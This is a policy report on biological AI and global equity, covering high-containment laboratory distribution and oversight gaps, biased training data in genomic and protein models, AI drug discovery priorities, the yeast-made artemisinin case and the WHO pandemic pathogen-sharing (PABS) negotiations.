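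Rich countries also have laboratories operating outside the rules. Moa, Muluneh and Macintyre discuss suspected illegal laboratories found in Reedley, California, in 2022–2023 and in Las Vegas in 2025.

GovAI proposes a registry of accidents and near misses, containment standards for automated laboratories, and safety checks by insurers, investors and grant-makers. It also proposes requiring proof of good biosafety for access to the AI models with the riskiest biological capabilities, which could shut out laboratories that can't afford certification.

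### Where the high-containment laboratories are

Laboratories have four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-3 is for agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease. BSL-4 adds further protection for work on life-threatening diseases that have no vaccine or treatment.

Nobody keeps a complete international register of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States. An earlier search of scientific papers found BSL-3 laboratories in only 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, but that method misses laboratories that publish little. Estimates of the number of BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110.

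King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* breaks down laboratories by region. Its BSL-4 figures include 18 laboratories that were planned or under construction. "BSL-3+" means a BSL-3 laboratory with extra precautions for riskier work.

| Region | BSL-4 | BSL-3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 26 | 21 |
| North America | 15 | 19 |
| Asia | 20 | 10 |
| Oceania | 4 | 1 |
| Africa | 3 | 2 |
| South America | 1 | 4 |

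Europe and North America have 81 of the 126 laboratories (64%). About three-quarters of the BSL-4 laboratories are in built-up areas, where more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles of the laboratory.

Most planned BSL-4 laboratories will be in countries that score relatively low on governance and stability, and King's College London found little sign that oversight had become stronger as more laboratories were built. HSToday reports that researchers in these countries say they need the laboratories, and COVID-19 made the shortage in some regions especially clear.

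According to Garbuglia and colleagues, 91.6% of the countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no guidelines on dual-use research. These countries have at most 53% of the laboratories, however, because the United States has nearly half of them and does have policies on dual-use research. Africa has a more basic and worrying gap, as 32 of 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements.

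Wealth and experience don't prevent laboratory accidents. In 2003, the SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. In 2007, a leaking pipe at a British high-containment site led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. In 2014, the main US public health agency mishandled anthrax bacteria and sent out a flu sample contaminated with a far more dangerous strain. We can't tell from this record which countries are safest, because many places don't require laboratories to report accidents, and places that investigate carefully will seem to have more accidents.

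### Gaps in rich countries' own rules

Most AI models come from richer countries, and an African biosafety committee has no say over a model released in California. Controls in rich countries are also incomplete. Fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse, according to NTI. In the United States, safeguards on the leading general-purpose models are mostly voluntary, and DNA screening rules don't bind the whole private market, as a report from Harvard's Belfer Center points out. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that US research oversight mainly covers federally funded work.

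*Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. Regulations with legal penalties cover a list of especially dangerous biological agents, but the country's main biosafety manual is only advisory. GAO condensed that manual into ten key components, none of which mentions AI. Masisi and colleagues found that African biosafety reviews lacked questions about AI, and this gap may therefore be common elsewhere.

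GAO also compared the US components with the rules of ten other G20 members and found wide variation. Australia, Canada and China matched most of the extra US precautions for high-risk agents and research. GAO used US guidance as the standard for comparison and didn't assess enforcement.

The common description of countries with poor oversight as the weak links in global security fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. Someone planning an attack can look for the supplier or country with the fewest checks, whereas accident risks add up across all laboratories. The United States has roughly 1,650 BSL-3 laboratories on the count above. If another country had ten, each ten times as accident-prone as an American one, the United States would still have about 16 times as many accidents.

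Governments can also use the label "weak link" to justify exclusion. They may deny a country's scientists tools, data and partnerships when they could instead help to train its inspectors. Jaime Yassif, a vice president at NTI, says security measures need to come with fair access to biotechnology. Otherwise, Yassif warns in *Generative biology* (AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad), "we risk reinforcing inequities even as we try to strengthen security". Playing down gaps in oversight would also be unfair, because the people living around an uninspected laboratory are often the first at risk.

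### Where a risk arises and where its damage falls

A country with a low oversight score may struggle to control risks that arise inside its borders, but the score doesn't show how much of the danger to the country's people comes from abroad.

In the hypothetical Region B, a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak leads to 50 expected deaths per million people. Suppose that nine-tenths of that chance comes from AI developers and laboratories in Region A. Perfect oversight in Region B would prevent only 5 of the 50 deaths, while halving the risk from Region A would prevent 22.5, more than four times as many. If nine-tenths came from Region B instead, perfect oversight there would prevent 45 deaths. Nobody knows the real proportions. NTI recommends that Global South countries add biosecurity to their own strategies and press for stronger rules in the countries where developers build the models.

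Local oversight matters most when the harm stays close to its source. In 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria spread through the air to a veterinary research institute and nearby communities. The city reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. *Brucella* rarely passes between people, so better controls at the factory could have protected nearly everyone who fell ill.

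## Who gains from biological AI, and who is left out?

In the hypothetical example at the start, new medicines saved 100 lives per million people each year in Region A and 10 in Region B. Several smaller disadvantages could together produce a gap that wide. A medicine designed with AI reaches a patient only if developers chose to work on that patient's disease, the model was trained on data that apply to the patient, somebody had the computers and laboratories to develop the medicine, and somebody could pay for it. If Region B did 56% as well as Region A at each of these four steps, it would get about a tenth of the benefit, because 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 is roughly 0.1. Closing the gap at one step would raise the lives saved in Region B only from 10 to about 18 per million.

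### Which diseases developers choose

AI drug companies have concentrated on cancer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a survey of 75 AI-discovered compounds that companies had tested in people since 2015, and about half of the studies were in cancer. Drug trials in general also lean towards cancer, though less strongly. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 1,421 cancer trials completed in 2025, about 31% of the entries in its table of nine disease areas. The comparison is rough because some trials fall into more than one area and the two counts cover different years. Completed infectious disease trials fell to 304 from 672 the year before, perhaps partly because COVID-19 research was winding down.

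The focus on cancer is partly due to the available data. Many of the programmes target kinases, a family of proteins for which researchers already have plenty of structures and test results. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes most of cancer's lead to these data, so the lead isn't evidence that AI works better on cancer than on other diseases. Past research spending produced the data, so companies that choose targets with plenty of data will tend to repeat the old priorities.

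Cancer also kills millions of people in poorer countries, and a good cancer drug could help them if they could get it. So far, AI has delivered few finished drugs to anyone. In the same survey, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, but only four of ten succeeded in phase II, about the industry's normal rate. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

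Neglected diseases are those that mainly affect people too poor to be a profitable market. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), an annual survey of funders, puts total spending on research into them at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money that went to specific diseases, while trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. Even tuberculosis research received only $806 million in 2023, far below the $5 billion a year that countries had agreed to aim for, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

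Dengue is an exception. Private companies have been spending more on dengue drugs, and Impact Global Health links this to a warming climate, which has made the disease seem a much closer threat.

AI could make drug discovery cheaper, but that alone may not change which diseases companies develop drugs for. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to discover and $400 million to test in people, and AI halves the cost of discovery. The total falls from $500 million to $450 million. A drug expected to earn $480 million becomes worth developing, but one expected to earn $50 million would still lose money. The same saving is more useful to a non-profit developer that doesn't need to earn its money back, because a budget that used to pay for nine drugs now pays for ten.

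So much depends on non-profit developers, whose funding is shrinking. In *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, Anderson (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, a single-dose cure for sleeping sickness, in June 2026. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) developed it with the drug company Sanofi. By November, as health aid declined, funders were discussing whether to let some non-profit developers disappear.

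### Early work on neglected problems

Snakebite mostly harms poor people in rural areas, and AI has already produced promising results for treating it. The usual treatment, antivenom, consists of antibodies that manufacturers collect from horses or other animals injected with venom. It is expensive and often works poorly against some small toxins in the venom of cobras and their relatives. In January 2025, researchers in the United States and Denmark reported in *Nature* that they had used AI to design new proteins that stick to these toxins and block them. The proteins protected mice from otherwise lethal doses of the toxins.

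Microbes can make such proteins in a tank, without animals, which might make treatment cheaper. But venom is a mixture of many toxins, so a usable product would probably need several designed proteins and would then have to be tested in people. Funding for snakebite research reached a record in 2023, according to Impact Global Health, while total funding for neglected diseases stagnated.

Researchers have also used AI to search for drugs against malaria and drug-resistant tuberculosis. A typical method is to train a model on the chemical structures of known malaria drugs, then use it to pick promising compounds from a large library. *AI-powered drug discovery for neglected diseases* reports that some malaria candidates found this way are in preclinical or clinical development. Preclinical candidates can be many years from reaching patients, and most fail.

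### Whose data the models learn from

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and most of these differences, called variants, are harmless. When a doctor finds an unfamiliar variant in a sick patient, it helps to know how common the variant is. A variant that causes a serious childhood disease is unlikely to be common, so doctors treat rarity as a reason for suspicion. Software that assesses variants can learn the same rule.

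The rule fails when the database includes too few people from some populations. A hypothetical database holds 100,000 people, of whom 96,000 have European ancestry and 1,000 come from Population B. A harmless variant is present in 3% of Population B and in nobody else. Only 30 people in the database, or 0.03%, carry it, so it appears a hundred times rarer than it is in Population B. If the software flags anything below 0.1% as suspicious, it will raise a false alarm for 30 of every 1,000 people from Population B. The software may also miss a harmful variant that occurs only in Population B, because its data include too few patients with the variant to show that it causes disease.

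The 96% in this example is close to a real figure. *Democratising Artificial Intelligence for Pandemic Preparedness and Global Governance* (Rocha, Bonidia and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that in 2009 more than 96% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which look for links between genetic variants and diseases, were of European descent. That figure is old and describes genetic studies rather than AI models, but a model can't learn about variants that nobody has recorded. The paper also points to a lack of racial diversity in the data behind AI tools for skin disease, medical imaging and diabetes.

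A model that compares proteins across species, without using data on human populations, avoids this particular mistake. It can have a different bias, towards species that scientists have studied heavily. A protein language model learns by reading millions of protein sequences and guessing the units that have been hidden from it. Once trained, it can score any sequence by how expected each unit is:

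*score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ*

Here *p₁* is the probability the model gives to the protein's actual first unit, and so on up to the last. A high score means the sequence is normal according to the model. Designers often treat the score as a sign that a protein will work well.

Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these models give systematically higher scores to proteins from some species, whatever the protein does, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species. Depending on the model, species accounted for between 26% and 69% of the variation in scores after controlling for the type of protein, according to a Valence Labs summary with the same title.

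This bias can spoil a design. Suppose an engineer wants an enzyme that survives high temperatures. Microbes from hot springs have such enzymes, but the model's training data contains few of them and the model gives them low scores. If the engineer keeps choosing changes that raise the score, the design may drift towards the enzymes of ordinary species and lose its heat tolerance. Ding and Steinhardt found that the bias could harm efforts to make proteins more heat-stable.

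Larger models have only partly reduced the problem. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested the ESM family of models on proteins from viruses, which are scarce in the training data. The models treated viral proteins as something between well-known cell proteins and random strings. Larger versions narrowed the gap, but much more for some virus families than for others. The models still captured information specific to viruses, so a model that scores poorly on viral proteins may still have learned something useful about them.

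This bias is against species rather than groups of people, and human proteins are among the best studied. But people would lose out if a neglected species, such as a local crop or a tropical parasite, mattered more to them than to others. Arcadia Science (2024), a biology company, notes that the databases grew without an overall plan for sampling the diversity of life. A fairly modest sequencing programme could reduce the gaps in coverage, although the countries that supplied the samples might reasonably ask what they would get in return.

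### Who has the computers and laboratories

Building a large biological AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and a few rich companies have most of it. *Black Box Biotech* (Thomas, 2024), a briefing for the South African campaign group African Centre for Biodiversity, lists seven technology giants working on AI-driven biology. Six are American (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Meta and Salesforce) and one is Chinese (Alibaba). Thomas chose the examples to make a point about corporate power, so the list isn't comprehensive. The RAND survey described earlier found biological tools from a much wider range of countries.

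Using a finished model is much easier than building one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, a job that could once take months of laboratory work. Anyone with an internet connection can look up more than 200 million of its predictions for free. A scientist studying a parasite in Ghana can therefore start from the same predicted shapes as one in Boston, without needing a large computer.

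Free access has two limits. The first is that a company can stop maintaining a free service. Thomas notes that Meta shut down its ESMFold project, a rival to AlphaFold, during large layoffs in 2023, although people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The second is that a predicted shape is only a starting point for a drug. Somebody still has to make and test the compound, and African laboratories often have to order their DNA from abroad. Free prediction therefore probably helps most in places that already have decent laboratories.

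Some groups in poorer countries are building their own tools. The AI4PEP network, which a Canadian research funder supports, runs 16 projects in countries that include Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana, Senegal, South Africa, Brazil and Peru. Rocha and colleagues, who belong to the network, describe three projects in Latin America and the Caribbean:

| Country | What the project does | Stage in October 2025 |
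|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Builds software that lets biologists and doctors analyse sequences and epidemics without being AI specialists | Open-source tools released, including BioAutoML and BioPrediction |
| Dominican Republic | Models the spread of viruses carried by *Aedes* mosquitoes, to warn of outbreaks | Predictive model planned |
| Peru | Trains AI to recognise respiratory infections from the sound of a cough | Pilot algorithms in training |

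These projects start from local problems that big companies may never address. They are also small, and most are some way from changing how patients are treated. Helping a biologist to analyse data faster is useful, but the benefit to patients is indirect and hard to measure. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that many institutions in the region have poor internet connections, too little computing power and too few people with the necessary skills. This admission is somewhat more credible because they have an interest in presenting the network as a success.

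The Brazilian approach seems the most promising of the three for closing the skills gap, because one tool can serve many laboratories. But software can't replace missing equipment, and general-purpose models may soon do much of what these specialised tools do for anyone who can afford a subscription.

### Who can buy the product

The best-documented attempt to use engineered biology to make a medicine for poor patients began long before today's AI. Artemisinin, the starting material for the main malaria treatments, comes from sweet wormwood, which farmers grow mostly in Asia and Africa. After WHO recommended artemisinin-based treatments in 2002, supply swung between shortage and glut. The Gates Foundation then funded a project to make artemisinin with engineered yeast.

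*Approaches and Recent Developments for the Commercial Production of Semi-synthetic Artemisinin* (Kung, Lund and colleagues, 2018) explains how researchers put wormwood genes into brewer's yeast, which then produced a chemical that a factory could convert into artemisinin. Sanofi began commercial production in 2013 and could make up to 60 tonnes a year, about a third of what the world needed.

Sanofi struggled to sell its yeast-derived artemisinin. *Stabilizing supply of artemisinin and artemisinin-based combination therapy*, written before the launch, cited a forecast of 50 tonnes in 2013 at $350 to $400 per kilogram. Sanofi needed about that price to break even. But plant-derived artemisinin then sold for less than $250 per kilogram for two years running, and Sanofi made none from yeast in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance*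 (2016). Other drug makers were reluctant to buy from Sanofi because it competed with them. Sanofi sold the factory to Huvepharma, a Bulgarian manufacturer.

Patients were getting cheaper treatment before the yeast product was on the market. In 2004, the foundation aimed to cut the price of a course of treatment from $2.40 to well under a dollar, and by 2012 the median price of Sanofi's own treatment was already $0.92. Prashant Yadav, a health-policy researcher then at the University of Michigan, thought the yeast had helped somewhat to keep artemisinin prices stable, but gave more credit to steady demand and to long-term contracts arranged by the Global Fund, an international body that pays for malaria drugs.

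The figures in Scientific American imply just under half a gram of artemisinin per treatment, so using yeast instead of plants would have added only roughly five to seven cents per patient. Buying 60 tonnes a year from yeast would have cost about $6 million to $9 million extra. PATH's *Semi-synthetic artemisinin for malaria treatment* compares this kind of spending to fire insurance, since nobody can order large amounts of yeast artemisinin at short notice when a harvest fails. PATH, the health organisation that led the project, has a stake in the product, but the comparison is fair. However, no single drug maker gains enough from the insurance to pay for it.

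AI could lower the cost of designing a medicine, but someone still has to buy it, and for the poorest patients the buyers have usually been aid agencies, whose budgets have fallen. Governments could also attach access conditions to research money. Article 9.5 of the Pandemic Agreement requires countries to develop policies on access to pandemic products that come out of publicly funded research. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) calls this one of the agreement's few binding commitments and describes existing policies that governments could copy. Article 9.5 could matter a lot for vaccines, which reached poor countries late during COVID-19, but it wouldn't cover a snakebite treatment or a drug that a company developed entirely with private money.

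### Farmers who grow what a factory could brew

Some people could lose income if a biological design succeeds. The ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, has argued for years that engineered microbes could take over markets that now support small farmers. In a submission on emerging biodiversity issues, ETC Group (2013) estimated that more than 100,000 farmers in Asia and Africa supplied wormwood, about 200,000 people produced vanilla, and 60,000 people in Haiti alone depended on vetiver, a grass whose oil goes into perfume. ETC Group's *Case Study* on artemisinin warned that drug companies might switch from wormwood farmers to a handful of microbial factories.

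Thomas, who used to work for the ETC Group, extends the argument to AI. The first claim is that AI-driven biology is oversold, because earlier generations of genetic engineering fell short of their bold promises and the new promises are "speculative". The second is that companies using AI to imitate natural products may undercut millions of small farmers.

The two halves conflict, because a technology that doesn't work can't replace anyone's crop. They can both be right if AI succeeds with some products and fails with others, or if hype alone does harm by scaring farmers and investors away from a crop. The first half has also become less convincing since 2024, because proteins that save mice from cobra toxins are more than speculation, though still far from a medicine.

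Artemisinin is a good test of the second half, and the yeast-made version did not replace the plant version as feared. By the end of 2015, Sanofi had used its yeast product in 39 million treatments by Scientific American's count, or 51 million by PATH's. The lower figure equals about a tenth of a year's worldwide demand. Huvepharma restarted production at roughly 20 tonnes a year, according to Green Career's *Custom substance questioned*. But drug makers have been slow to adopt the yeast version because the plant version costs less. In May 2026, PATH's *Antimalarial market shifts and the future role of artemisinin* still described yeast artemisinin as a potential safeguard.

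The farmers may still have done badly. PATH says that a single country now produces 97% of the artemisinin in global health supply chains. It doesn't name the country, but it is almost certainly China, whose artemisinin market PATH studied separately in 2025. If the figure is right, growers everywhere else and artemisinin made with yeast together account for at most 3% of the market. That leaves African farmers with very little of the trade, probably more because of competition from other farmers than from yeast-based production.

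Sources also disagree about whether the yeast made artemisinin prices less stable. Jacqueline Dalziell, who studied the case with Wendy Rogers in *Are the ethics of synthetic biology fit for purpose?* (2022), says that it "exacerbated an already volatile market". Scientific American quotes PATH as saying prices were steadier after the launch. Prices swung before the yeast arrived, and PATH's *Understanding the Chinese artemisinin market landscape* (2025) mentions reports of drastic swings long afterwards, when yeast supplied little of the market. The main cause seems to be the farming cycle, in which high prices lead to overplanting and then a crash. Extra supply from the yeast during a glut could still have pushed prices down a bit further for farmers with little to spare.

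The yeast failed to take over mostly because of cost, which better design could change. To match a plant price of $250, Sanofi would have needed to cut its costs by about 30% to 40%. Kung and colleagues, who worked for the company that engineered the yeast and held shares in it, identified one bottleneck, a plant enzyme in the yeast that converted only 55% of an intermediate chemical into the desired one. They estimated that testing every possible single change to that enzyme would take well over 10,000 laboratory assays. Biological AI models are used to predict which changes are worth testing, so the next attempt might come much closer to the plant's price.

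The project's leaders did not always describe it as a backup for farmers. According to the sociologist Claire Marris, the aim of supplementing the crop came later and helped answer critics who worried about farmers' livelihoods. Jay Keasling, the project's lead scientist, said in 2016 that he hoped yeast would one day become the main source.

Crops that sell for a high price per kilogram are probably more at risk than wormwood, because factories can undercut them more easily. The moral case for cheap artemisinin is also strong, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, many of them small children. Keeping a medicine expensive to protect its growers would be hard to defend when helping them switch crops would cost less. A cheaper perfume ingredient would benefit the public much less, and 60,000 people in Haiti could lose their income because of it.

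Thomas argues that Indigenous peoples and local communities can lose twice. Companies train models on genetic sequences that often came from these communities' territories, then may use the models to make substitutes for what the communities sell. Something similar happened with wormwood. Chinese herbalists used the plant for two thousand years, scientists found its active substance, artemisinin, and engineers later moved the plant's genes into yeast. Growers earn money when wormwood is sold, but a company that has the yeast strain, or an AI model that already contains the plant's information, can keep producing without buying more of the plant.

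## Who supplies the biological data, and what do they get in return?

In early 2007, Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories. Like other countries, it had been giving its flu viruses to WHO's network for free, and the network passed them on to vaccine companies. Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, objected when she learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. Indonesia had recorded more deaths from H5N1 than any other country, but in a pandemic it would have had to wait behind richer buyers for a vaccine made from its own virus.

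Indonesia's refusal to share samples was risky for its own people as well as for everyone else, since scientists need recent samples to spot dangerous changes in the virus. But it pushed other governments to negotiate. In 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies that receive flu samples sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating around 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or reserving a similar share for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about half of its running costs, roughly $28 million a year.

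The framework has not yet been tested in a flu pandemic, and it did not apply to COVID-19 because it covers only influenza. It also left out sequence data, which South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) calls a critical gap. A sequence is a virus's genetic code written out as text. A company that can make a vaccine from this text may never need the sample, so it may never have to sign the contract that comes with it.

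Sharing data can also bring immediate losses. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and South Africa promptly reported it to WHO. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report, so it had already reached Europe. The bans hit southern Africa's tourist trade just before its busiest season, and South African scientists warned that cancelled flights would delay deliveries of the chemicals they needed for more sequencing. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. A share of a future vaccine wouldn't make up for these losses, and the next country to find a variant may hesitate to report it.

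### Why AI makes the data harder to pay for

Under access and benefit-sharing rules, users of genetic material or data give something back to those who provided it. These rules were written for physical material. The UN's 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each country's rights over the genetic resources in its territory, so a company that wants a rainforest plant is supposed to get permission and agree on terms before taking it.

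Benefit-sharing works less well for digital sequence information, meaning genetic sequence data held in databases, than for physical samples. John and Chandrashekar (2026) explain in *CBD COP17* that companies can use such data to develop medicines, cosmetics or crops without handling the organism. They cite an analysis by Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, which found that the major databases let people download sequences anonymously. Suppliers who don't know about a download can't ask for a share of the profits from it.

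AI would make it difficult to decide whom to pay even if the databases recorded every download. A biological AI model learns from millions of sequences, and what it designs may not closely resemble any of them. For example, it isn't obvious which country, if any, should have been paid for the glowing protein designed with ESM3.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million sequences, of which 500,000 came from Country C. The company uses the model to design an enzyme that earns $200 million a year, and it agrees to give back 0.1% of that, or $200,000 a year. If that money is divided equally among the sequences, Country C gets $1,000 a year.

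Equal shares may be unfair, because some sequences probably improved the model much more than others. An alternative is to pay each country according to how much worse the model would be without its data, but each might then be owed almost nothing. If the company removed Country C's sequences and retrained the model, the enzyme might hardly change, because other countries supplied similar sequences. The same could be true of every other country, even though the model couldn't exist if all their data were removed.

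This is a good argument for having users pay into a common fund instead of tracing each product to its source, but it applies less to pathogens. A vaccine against a new virus usually depends on the sequence of that virus or a close relative, so it is fairly clear whose data mattered. AI might weaken this link if models trained on older viruses let developers do most of the work before they receive the new sequence.

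### The missing part of the Pandemic Agreement

Countries approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) for a later annex. The agreement can't take effect until they finish that annex.

Under Article 12 of the agreement, a country that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential would quickly share samples and sequences, and participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, each manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they came off the production line, with at least 10% of production donated and the rest of the 20% offered at affordable prices. The COVID-19 simulations described earlier suggest that sharing vaccines early saves many more lives than sharing them late.

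Twenty percent would still be far from an equal share. If WHO sent its 20% of doses to the poorer half of the world's people and the richer half bought the other 80%, the richer half would have four times as many doses per person. The real gap might be smaller, because some poorer countries would also make or buy their own doses.

Many developing countries want the annex to go further. More than 80 of them, with about 75% of the world's population, belong to two negotiating blocs called the Africa Group and the Group for Equity. In December 2025 the blocs proposed that nobody should receive samples or sequences without first signing a contract. South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries that supports these proposals, sets out the main terms:

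- Commercial users would pay up to 1.5% of their gross revenue from each product or service that used the material or data.
- Manufacturers would also reserve 20% of production during international health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic, and supply it at not-for-profit prices.
- Nobody could claim patents or other intellectual property over the materials, the sequences or anything developed from them.

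The words "product or service" could cover an AI company that sells access to a model trained on pathogen sequences, as well as a company that sells vaccines. The patent ban seems the hardest to get because drug companies rely on patents to recover their costs. South Centre itself describes a compromise in which WHO would receive free licences to pass on to manufacturers in developing countries.

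The European Union and other industrialised countries object to applying full contracts to everyone from the earliest stages of research. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a report for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, summarises their concerns that heavy requirements could slow research, burden small companies most and encourage users to get their data elsewhere.

South Centre replies that a March 2026 draft was unbalanced in the other direction, because it would have obliged countries to share pathogens while leaving companies free not to join. Countries' duties could have begun before any manufacturer had joined, so South Centre wants those duties to wait until enough manufacturers have signed. That seems a modest request, given that Article 12 puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing".

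### Two models for sharing pathogens

In July 2026, the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a design for the whole system. Both designs include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, databases that meet common standards, and binding contracts with manufacturers. Both would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences, so that people could trace where they came from and where they went. Buder points out that an identifier creates no legal duty by itself.

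They disagree about who holds the data and when users must commit to giving something back:

| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data stay | With the country or a regional centre | In databases that WHO recognises |
| How users reach the data | They register once and send requests; only the results leave | They accept terms of use; some databases require registration |
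| When manufacturers sign a contract | Before access | Before access, after it or not at all, depending on what the supplying country chose |
| Sharing outside the system | The model has no other route | Allowed |

In *An operational landing zone for an equitable PABS System* (2026), the EU presents its hybrid model, in which a country that supplies a sample chooses one of three settings. Green lets the recipient have the sample under a basic shipping agreement, with no duty to share benefits. Orange requires the recipient to commit to signing a benefit-sharing contract, and red requires the recipient to sign the contract before getting the sample. The EU argues that negotiators should compare this model with today's patchwork of arrangements, and that no country would have to share openly.

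A country's freedom to insist on a contract before sharing data on a virus may give it little bargaining power, because once the virus has spread, a company needs only one source. If ten countries have the virus and each has a 20% chance of sharing without a contract, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This assumes that they choose independently. A firm agreement within the Africa Group would lower the chance.

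Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network makes a related objection in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). She argues that the hybrid model breaks the agreement's promise of equal footing because it lets samples move without benefit-sharing conditions and lets sequences go to databases whose users are anonymous. Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that promotes a global public health convention, thinks a hybrid better reflects how scientists behave. Scientists used several databases, some open and some restricted, in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Finch would add identifiers that show how people use the data, and enforceable duties to share benefits.

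The federated model also has practical problems. Its supporters cite a European project that links genomic data across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show that the model would work during an outbreak in a country with unreliable power and few data specialists. The plan's regional centres could help.

The federated model would also change how developers train AI. They usually download a whole database and run through it many times, which is much more demanding than a single query. They would instead have to train where the data are held. If "only the results leave", negotiators would need to decide whether a trained model counts as a result. Allowing trained models to leave could let a developer take away much of the information in the data without removing any sequences. But if they have to stay, researchers may avoid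 the system and train on open databases. Some pathogen data may also be too dangerous to release openly, which is a separate reason for controls.

### Where the talks stand

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports some progress at the September session. Negotiators broadly agreed that a country would assess the risk of a newly detected pathogen, notify WHO, share the pathogen through designated institutions and attach an identifier. They did not agree on whether these steps would be legally required, or on how soon a country would have to notify WHO. Many developed countries wanted a 24-hour limit.

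Countries also disagreed about outbreaks that never become pandemics. Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network and relies partly on unnamed delegates, reports that some developed countries wanted access to the pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising medical products during those emergencies. If benefits begin only when a pandemic is declared, a country with Ebola outbreaks could supply samples for decades and receive nothing under that part of the deal.

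Talks resumed on 2 November. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and several other countries, called access and benefit-sharing inseparable. Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The session ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments reaffirmed their aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

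The United States has been negotiating directly with African governments. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* describes pressure on them to accept deals that would trade pathogen information for health aid. African countries say they want to share this information only through the WHO system, but a health minister whose budget has just been cut may find it hard to refuse money now for the sake of vaccines in a future pandemic. Each deal would also give manufacturers another way to avoid the WHO contracts.

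### Should companies owe something for access or for sales?

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American non-profit that works on access to medicines, thinks negotiators are wrong to attach the duties to access. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that controlling access gives countries little leverage because companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. Restricting access also slows the scientific work everybody needs in an outbreak, and tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical.

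KEI would instead have governments require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access to the product. This requirement would apply regardless of where the company got the virus or whether an AI model had helped, so the tracing problem would largely disappear.

KEI's plan differs from what the drug industry has asked for, although both separate access from benefit-sharing. NUS Centre for International Law's *Comments on PABS Systems INB 9* (2024) describes an offer from the main industry federation under which companies would get free access to pathogens and their sequences and accept mandatory commitments in return. Under KEI's plan, a company that refused to make commitments couldn't sell its product.

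Supporters of the link to access reasonably argue that countries would share quickly once they could see what they would get in return. Pakistan made this argument in November on behalf of the Eastern Mediterranean region, and said that being able to find a sequence somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". On this view, the contract matters as much for trust as for leverage. Without it, a country that finds a new virus has less reason to report it promptly, and companies could lose weeks before they have a sequence to work from.

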